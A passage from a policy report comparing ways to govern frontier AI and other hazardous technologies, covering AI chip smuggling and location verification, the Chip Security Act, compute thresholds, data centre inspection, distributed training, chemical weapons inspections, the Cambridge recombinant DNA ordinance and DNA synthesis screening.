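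Smugglers often buy the chips legally in a third country. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months, and a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud.

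*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the likely routes of AI chips, which included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of one importer that had handled $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

CSIS describes claims that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used a more direct method, obtaining more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If the claims are true, a buyer with a false identity got past the one manufacturer that so much of the supply depends on. Even a single gatekeeper has difficulty meeting Kraakman's condition that it be able to prevent misconduct reliably.

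In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports.

### Tracking a chip after its sale

The leading proposal for finding diverted chips is to time how long they take to answer a message. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message and times the round trip. The chip signs its reply cryptographically to prove its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light.

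If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 5 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be there, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is elsewhere, because network congestion can also cause delays.

This takes little new equipment. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers suggested that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, excluding staff and the investigation of suspicious results.

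The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to a secondhand account in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using the chip. An owner in Malaysia could pass every check while renting the chip to a developer in China.

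In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concluded that location checks were affordable, though not trivially cheap, and would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But it found significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. It favoured a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious. An independent organisation certified by BIS would run the servers. A single body would have to know where each chip was supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, because a chip's location alone would not show that it was in the wrong place.

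The think tank CNAS (2025) had proposed that BIS collect some of that information by requiring notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Nuclear licensees already send a comparable report whenever they ship or receive a gram or more of nuclear material.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its sponsors' aim was to make companies keep track of advanced chips abroad, but the bill has become more flexible with each revision. The version that Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative, offered as an addition to the annual defence bill, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lets the Commerce Department choose among four approaches:

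- periodic inspections or inventories where the chips are supposed to be;
- regular statements by an American company, or another that officials consider reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- timed signals from landmark servers;
- any other method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department would have to report to Congress within 210 days of the law's enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and bring them into force within a year. It would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The text does not direct officials to require hardware changes or a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely. It also does not direct them to apply any of these rules, including the tracking requirement, to chips inside the United States.

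*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, identifies two weaknesses that can be checked against the bill's text. "Periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive or borrow some to fill the gaps. The deadline for the main requirement also doubled, from 180 days in the original bill to a year. Rehman was reading a version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which required the final regulations to include a duty to report chips whose location a company could not confirm. By June, the bill said that the regulations "may include" this duty.

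The chip industry fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

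Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale, because chips sit inside other devices and servers, often in opaque or many-layered computing infrastructure. This is a fair objection to continuous tracking, but it has less force against an occasional check that a chip is still in the right part of the world. Nvidia already has a tool that does something similar for more than 100,000 chips.

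Another objection is that foreign buyers may choose a Chinese supplier because they suspect that an American chip with a tracking function also contains a means of spying or sabotage. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. Timed signals do not expose the data on a chip, but a customer may not believe an American company that says so. For now, Chinese chips remain well behind in quality and quantity, which limits buyers' alternatives.

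On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. Voltgrid News found no start date in the announcement, no list of covered chips, and no stated consequence for companies that declined.

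The tracking bill is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version, according to a July item from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported the measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so the details could still change. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so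 the tracking requirement will probably become law.

### Objections to compute as a lever

Knowing where every chip is would matter less if developers needed fewer of them. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the main limits of compute governance. The usual reply is that the leading companies also benefit from better algorithms and use the compute they save to train more capable models, so the most advanced models still need an enormous number of chips. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 10,000 times more compute for GPT-4 than for GPT-2, despite the improvements in between.

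How well this reply works depends on which models a government fears. If the danger comes from the newest and least familiar abilities, the threshold can rise with the frontier and still cover a few companies, as Belfield expects. But if a particular ability is dangerous in itself, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after better models appear. The threshold for that ability would have to fall as algorithms improved, from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years at the threefold rate, so a single threshold can't cover both kinds of danger.

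Sastry and colleagues concede that a specialised model, for example one with a military use, could pose a major risk while using far less compute than a frontier model. Controls on chips would do little to restrict such models, so governments would have to control something else, such as the biological materials discussed in the previous section.

Thresholds also date from a period when developers used most of their compute for pretraining. Developers now use a great deal for later training and for letting the finished model work longer on each problem. California counts later training towards its threshold, and the European Commission's guidelines also count compute used to generate artificial training data, but neither counts compute used to run the finished model.

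That omission matters because the chips are free for other work once training ends. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight. The 32,000 chips in the example could therefore run a model with 100 billion weights at up to 64 million tokens per second, assuming the same utilisation, which is optimistic for generating text. A developer could use that capacity to run a very large number of copies of the model as software engineers or researchers inside the company. The compute counted towards a training threshold would not rise, however many copies the developer ran. Controls on chips would still limit the number of copies, because running them takes chips. This is one reason to think that a licence to hold chips would stay useful for longer than a threshold for training.

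Distillation poses a further problem, because a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers and gain some of the stronger model's abilities with less compute. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers everywhere do distil their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself. The dispute is over using a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

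People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, distillation has weakened export controls on chips in a way that customs inspections can't detect. But distillation depends on access to a stronger model, so it helps a developer catch up more than lead, and the stronger model's owner can try to detect and block the accounts involved. Training the distilled model also requires chips. New York's legislature tried to account for distillation in 2025 by passing a version of the RAISE Act that covered some distilled models even if they fell below the main threshold.

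Controls may also encourage China to make its own chips, because it cannot rely on buying American ones. Transformer mentions reported plans to triple China's production of AI chips in a year. American officials cannot withhold chips made in Chinese factories. Supporters of export controls answer that China would build its own industry anyway, and that restricting chipmaking machines as well as chips delays it. The MATCH Act follows this reasoning.

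### Regulating the company instead of the model

Several of these difficulties arise because a threshold applies to one model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed placing the duties on large developers instead. The rules would cover a company based on something like its yearly spending on AI research and development. The company would have to manage the risks from all its frontier work, including internal use.

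A rule based on a company's research spending handles changes in technique better than a threshold for each model. If the company shifted its spending from pretraining to later training, or to running thousands of copies of a model, that spending would still count. Nor could it escape the rule by dividing the work among several smaller models. Accountants already audit research budgets, so officials could check the figure without measuring training runs.

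A rule for big spenders can miss small or secretive developers. A company that distils a stronger model for a few million dollars would fall outside it, and a firm could try to move its research into subsidiaries or partners unless the law counted them together. California's compromise starts from the compute used for a model and adds heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is exempt from those heavier duties, though its research is the kind that is hardest to regulate. Spending would be a better measure than revenue for such a firm.

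Company-based rules also need an effective penalty, which chip controls could provide. A regulator can fine a frontier developer for a violation, but the developer may think the fine worth paying if it expects to win a race. The power to stop the developer from acquiring more chips would be harder to ignore.

### The five tests applied to chips

The answers differ for chips abroad and chips in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

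| Test | Advanced chips exported from the United States | The same chips inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong for a new frontier model, weaker for matching an older one, and weak for specialised models | The same |
| Visibility | Poor so far; better if the tracking bill becomes law | No official register of owners |
| Denial | Officials can refuse an export licence, but smugglers get chips through and nobody can easily recover them | No general power to refuse a sale or take chips back |
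| Timing | Before training, but one purchase serves for many runs | It would act before training if a licence existed |
| Reach | Covers foreign buyers of American technology, whoever funds them; weaker for Chinese-made chips | Could cover every private developer, but no law uses it |

AI chips are harder to do without than most laboratory materials, at least for anyone trying to build the most capable model in the world. American officials have spent years trying to locate chips in Malaysia and Shenzhen, but no licence requires a company in the United States to tell them how many it has. Officials have to rely on what the company discloses or find the building where it keeps the chips.

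## Inspecting places: laboratories, chemical plants and data centres

A laboratory or data centre has an address and an owner. Even a company that funds all its own research needs planning permission, power, sewers and waste disposal, and a government can attach conditions to these. It can also send inspectors, withdraw a permit or close the building, and the company can't quickly move the building elsewhere.

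### The Cambridge ordinance

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease, and in 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that graded laboratories from P1, the least strict, to P4. Following the guidelines was a condition of federal funding, so a company that took no federal money could ignore them.

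*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, became a public dispute. In February 1976 the university used the classified section of a local paper to advertise a public meeting about renovating space for research on cells and viruses. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story on the argument, which one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed.

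Vellucci had often picked fights with Harvard. He called hearings, asked why such work belonged in one of the country's most crowded cities, and recalled finding masses of dead fish in the Charles River as a boy. He treated the laboratory as a possible source of local pollution. That made it a public health matter, and Massachusetts cities had long had broad powers over public health.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the NIH's, and in February 1977 the council agreed by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered every such experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. It made the NIH guidelines compulsory, added checks on workers'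 health and on the bacteria's resistance to antibiotics, and banned P4 work. It also created a biohazards committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. The fine for a violation was only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close the facility.

The 1977 ordinance did not require permits. The city added that requirement after private companies arrived, beginning with Biogen, a biotechnology firm headquartered in Switzerland. Biogen's 1980 inquiry about opening a laboratory revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the ordinance two years earlier. The committee had also lost too many members to function.

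Biogen helped to revive the rules. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its executives reasoned that Cambridge had already been through its fight over recombinant DNA, while neighbouring towns might still impose rules of any kind. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected mainly to a yearly review of its permit, which could have closed the site after Biogen had spent millions of dollars there. The council's 1981 revision created a separate approval process for large-scale work and replaced the yearly review with a yearly inspection. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the revision was aimed mainly at private manufacturers, who had to help pay for professional enforcement staff.

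A later version, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), requires a permit from any person or corporation that uses recombinant DNA. Permits last a year, and holders must agree to follow the NIH guidelines and admit inspectors. Officials can revoke a permit after a hearing. If they find an immediate and severe threat, they can close a laboratory first and hold the hearing afterwards. Even a company that has never applied for a federal grant must therefore follow the NIH guidelines to use recombinant DNA in Cambridge.

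### How the companies fared

The Genetics Institute, another early biotechnology firm, tried to avoid the Cambridge rules. It chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had none. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It next tried a hospital district in Boston, where residents had spent years fighting a diesel power station. Boston responded with an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The company opened a laboratory there but had no room for manufacturing, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge. Its chief executive recalled that Vellucci promised to "roast" him at the public hearing but said privately that he wanted the company to come.

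The inspections did not prevent mistakes. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president took water samples from nearby sewers. Biogen was then negotiating for a pilot factory, and the city still let it open one the following year.

By 2000, more than 40 companies were working with recombinant DNA in Cambridge (Lipson and Chalfen, *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, 2000). Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with rules on such work by 2024. The state's biotechnology trade association promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, and lenders and landlords asked the city's committee for proof that it had approved a company.

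The companies might have come anyway, because of Harvard and MIT. In California, biotechnology firms tended to choose lenient towns. One firm, Cetus, stayed in Emeryville after the town passed rules, hoping nobody would enforce them. Researchers could also take a forbidden or delayed experiment elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, feared delays in Cambridge and did important gene-cloning work at Porton Down, a British government laboratory. The ordinance became popular with business as scientists were losing their fear of recombinant DNA, so the city never had to enforce it against a company determined to do something dangerous.

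The legal basis survived a challenge in the mid-1980s, when Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm studying toxic chemicals for the Defense Department, sued over a Cambridge ban on storing them. The state's highest court upheld the ban and found that federal law did not override stricter local health rules.

### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens private industry in most of the world to inspection. It bans chemical weapons, but governments could not also ban many of the ingredients, because they are used to make pesticides, plastics and medicines. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to ordinary factories to check that they make only what their owners say they make.

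The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, which then pass laws that bind companies. Britain's law requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors. About 350 organisations report each year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

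The duties depend on the chemical. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses. A last category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment could in some cases make a weapon. Such a plant is subject to verification if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

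These figures come from OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on its work in 2024. The last column assumes that inspectors keep up the 2024 pace and visit every site once before returning to any.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Visited in 2024 | Years to visit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

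For the last two types, inspectors choose sites partly at random and give less weight to those they have already visited. Governments also negotiated limits on the number of visits. In the United States, Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) regulations cap visits at 20 a year across both types.

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would carry away their trade secrets. The treaty therefore allows "managed access", which lets the inspected country restrict what inspectors see as long as they can still do their job. Staff may cover a control panel, log off computers or put away papers, and the laboratory analysis may be limited to whether a listed chemical is present. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells American plants to identify confidential business information before the inspectors arrive. Managed access works because the inspectors are checking for something specific. At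 a plant that makes unlisted chemicals, they mainly want to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical, and they can do that without seeing a pesticide's recipe.

Inspectors made 241 industry visits a year from 2015 to 2019. This fell to about 80 during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, then recovered to 200 in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. The plan for 2026 was 210, but the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned in March that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might make that impossible.

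In 2024 inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", meaning doubts about compliance that they could not settle, but they found many errors in the paperwork. They asked for more information in 108 of the 200 cases, and three of the sites they visited turned out not to qualify for inspection. They took samples on only six visits. The sending and receiving countries' declarations differed for 567 of the 807 international transfers above the reporting threshold.

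Inspectors who find no violations at declared sites still learn little about undeclared ones. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and submitted a declaration that inspectors have been trying to complete ever since. More than 100 locations may have been involved in its weapons programme. After the government fell, inspectors visited 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard.

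The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not, but no country has ever requested one.

### Laboratories that nobody has counted

A government can also lose track of laboratories that nobody is hiding. The United States has no complete register of its high-containment laboratories, which handle dangerous microbes at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (the levels that replaced P3 and P4). In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked twelve federal agencies about these laboratories and found that none was responsible for tracking them all or knew how many there were.

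The GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that officials knew the number of biosafety level 4 laboratories, of which there are only a few, but not the number of level 3 laboratories. Level 3 laboratories registered to hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as dangerous, increased from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. That count left out laboratories that worked only on unlisted pathogens. A 2013 audit found that there was still no single agency responsible for high-containment laboratories.

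Cambridge officials know about the city's laboratories because each one needs a local permit. Reedley had no such system, and a garden hose led its officials to Zhu's laboratory.

### Finding a data centre

A large AI data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory. Epoch AI keeps a public database of the biggest ones, compiled from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so analysts can estimate how much power the machines in a building can draw by counting the cooling units outside and measuring their fans. Applications for air permits often list the backup generators, which analysts can use to make another estimate.

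In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first among operating sites, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power (the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling). Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns the site, which is in Memphis, Tennessee. It could power more than twenty of the 45-megawatt training runs in the earlier example at once.

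Outsiders can sometimes catch a discrepancy. At the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, the company ran gas turbines before it had an air permit for them. It had applied to operate 15, but in spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35. Thermal images suggested that most were running.

Smaller sites are harder to pick out. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would draw 4.5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre, and a company can put the chips in an existing building. The first Colossus opened in a former appliance factory. A regulator looking for unexplained computing power could start with an official register. Since 2024 the European Union has required data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy and water use to a central database, although its purpose is to improve efficiency.

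### Permit disputes in 2026

American cities and counties have used their permit powers against many data centres. In January 2026 the councils of Madison, Wisconsin, and New Orleans paused new projects for up to a year so that they could write zoning rules. In Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis, residents objected to a state air permit for 41 gas turbines meant to power the Colossus 2 data centre. Opponents in these and similar disputes complained about electricity bills, water, noise, air pollution and land use, and none of the three cases here was about what the machines would compute.

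In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed safeguards, including some against dangers from AI itself. It has not become law. The pause would limit future computing capacity but would not restrict how developers use the chips they already have.

A city could in theory copy Cambridge and make compliance with AI safety rules a condition of a building permit. Its legal position would be weaker, because Cambridge acted to protect people who lived near the laboratory, while a dangerous model poses no greater risk to a data centre's neighbours than to anyone else. A city that wants the tax revenue also has little reason to turn away a data centre over a risk that isn't local.

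### What the machines are doing

An inspector inside a data centre would see rows of similar cabinets whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or running experiments. Power use offers some clues. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, which can make the site's power draw swing up and down. Power used to serve customers varies more with the time of day. But in later training the model generates huge numbers of practice answers, which looks much like serving customers. An operator can also run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

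The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reviews ways to check what a data centre's chips are doing without exposing a company's secrets. Belfield describes another method, based on surprise challenges to individual chips.

| Method | What an outsider could learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by people | Whether records support the company's account | Needs access and trust |
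| Challenges to random chips | Whether a chip is in use | Nothing about what it is computing |
| Sealed meters for power and data traffic | How hard the chips work and how much they communicate | No direct view of the computation |
| Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips | The result of an agreed test, with the model and the test both kept private | Probably not secure against every government |
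| Verification built into future chips | Potentially any property of the computation | Years away, and some experts think it impossible |
| Neutral data centres that rival parties build and guard together | Whether sensitive work follows agreed rules | Needs the rivals to cooperate |

Confidential computing comes closest to managed access. The company and the inspector agree on a program and each supplies an input. Each then sees the result but not the other's input.

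With random challenges, an auditor does not have to check every chip. If a hidden run uses 1% of a company's chips, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing it. But learning that a chip is busy helps only if its owner has said it is idle, and companies rarely leave expensive chips idle.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more informative check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of each training run, and the inspectors could repeat short stretches of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. The developer would have to explain any fingerprint that matched no declared run. The scheme requires changes to the chips' software and protection against tampering, so it is not ready for use.

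The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed widely about built-in verification. The most optimistic thought that tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it could not be done. In its brief, the board therefore expects any early system to rely on simpler methods, such as self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify.

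Those estimates concern rival states, which might take a chip apart to defeat the check. A government dealing with a company on its own territory has an easier task because it can question employees under oath, protect those who report violations and prosecute anyone who falsifies the logs. Belfield suggests starting with anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, then adding inspections to confirm that the reports are accurate and that nobody has tampered with the chips. Even so, AI inspectors would lack the main advantage of chemical inspectors, who can detect a nerve agent by testing a sample. No comparable test can establish that a set of chips has not trained a forbidden model.

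### Training across several sites

A developer could also divide a training run among several buildings. Belfield concedes that the case for controlling compute weakens if this becomes practical. Google already did it with Gemini Ultra in 2023, using fast links between its own data centres. Training over ordinary connections between distant sites is harder.

In standard training, the chips combine their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each exchange involves about 200 gigabytes, which take 160 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If a step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips would wait 94% of the time.

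Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, reduces the waiting by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, the chips in the example would wait about 3% of the time. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the method has to combine them carefully to avoid producing a worse model.

Experiments suggest that training across distant sites can be only modestly slower. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing in that arrangement, and 96% when all the machines were in the United States. At those rates, a run that would take 90 days without any waiting would take 108 days across the three continents and 94 days within the United States. In April 2026 Google DeepMind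 reported training a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Its newer method, Decoupled DiLoCo, was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over such links.

These models are small. One of the largest trained over the public internet, Covenant-72B (2026), has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of the Californian one. Nobody has publicly shown that the same methods can train a frontier model over ordinary connections.

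If they do, someone could split a secret 45-megawatt run among about ten sites of roughly 5 megawatts each, none of which would stand out in a satellite image. Sealed meters would also become less useful, because the sites would exchange far less data than inspectors expect from a training run. Splitting the run would not change the developer's legal duties, since the thresholds count the total compute. The developer would still have to obtain about 32,000 chips and rely on staff at ten sites to keep the run secret.

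### The five tests applied to places

| Test | Laboratories and chemical plants | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong, though a small laboratory fits in a warehouse | Strong for a frontier run, but a developer may be able to split it among smaller sites |
| Visibility | Good where owners must declare or get a permit, poor elsewhere | Good for the largest buildings, poor for what happens inside them |
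| Denial | Officials can refuse permits and, in Cambridge, close the premises | Officials can refuse construction or power, but the permits concern land, energy and pollution |
| Timing | Before work starts in Cambridge; many chemical plants wait decades for a visit | Before construction, but one building serves for many runs |
| Reach | Every firm in the area, whoever pays; the chemical treaty covers 193 countries | Every site in the area; a developer can build or rent elsewhere |

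A responsible owner is harder to find when a data centre rents out its chips. The company that holds the building permit may have hundreds of customers, and an inspector who wants to know which of them is training a model would have to start by asking that company.

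## Suppliers who must check their customers: DNA makers and cloud companies

Laboratories that order synthetic DNA and developers that rent AI chips both depend on suppliers that can identify their customers, examine orders, refuse or report them, and keep records for investigators. DNA suppliers have done this, with varying thoroughness, for about twenty years, and they are the closest precedent for asking cloud companies to do the same.

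### How a DNA supplier checks an order

A DNA synthesis company makes genetic material to match a sequence the customer sends. The company confirms who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known organisms. If the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, a human expert reviews the order.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group. Under it, an expert accepts an order, accepts it after further checks on the customer, or rejects it. Members promise to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to institutions that do legitimate research, and they keep records for eight years. American guidance recommends the same period because prosecutors have eight years to charge someone with possessing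 a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

DNA suppliers have an advantage over most gatekeepers because each order specifies the exact product. A company that sells laboratory mice, by contrast, can't tell from an order form what experiment the mice are for.

Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it. If 80% of suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who tries five at random has a 67% chance of reaching one that doesn't, and a buyer who tries ten has an 89% chance. Refusing orders does little to stop persistent buyers unless suppliers also report them to the police, who then have a name to investigate. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and wants would-be attackers to be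 unable to tell which suppliers are lax.

Competition discourages screening, which costs money and slows delivery. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that customers may prefer a supplier that delivers faster and asks fewer questions. Until recently, there was no agreed way to verify a supplier's claim that it screened, so a company that did screen could lose business to one that only claimed to.

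### Voluntary screening

Some DNA suppliers began screening after the attacks of 2001. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

In 2009 DNA manufacturers disagreed over how thoroughly to check orders. A group of German firms wanted experts to examine the closest match to each order. But the price of DNA was falling, so paying the experts took up a growing share of the revenue from each sale. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically checking orders against a preselected list instead, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. They dropped the idea within months after critics objected, and that November they joined three other companies in founding the IGSC, whose protocol kept the expert review.

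The US government issued its own guidance in 2010. Though it was voluntary, a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance was widespread, according to Epstein and colleagues. The institute also noted that federally funded scientists bought so much DNA that requiring them to use compliant suppliers would give companies a strong incentive to screen. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). In a test that Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that adequate screening would have stopped.

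### The federal funding requirement

In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal money. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal life sciences grants would have to buy DNA, and machines for making it, from suppliers that vouched for their own compliance with the framework.

The framework came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In May 2025 Trump issued an order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote that more than 400 days had passed since the order and asked whether a new version existed.

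The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* welcomes it as a workable system with penalties behind it. A supplier that wants to sell to federal grantees must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
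- verify its customers' identities;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The government will publish a list of approved suppliers, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises research organisations to prepare before the purchasing deadlines. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to monitor what their staff buy.

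The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering it from an outside company. It therefore requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

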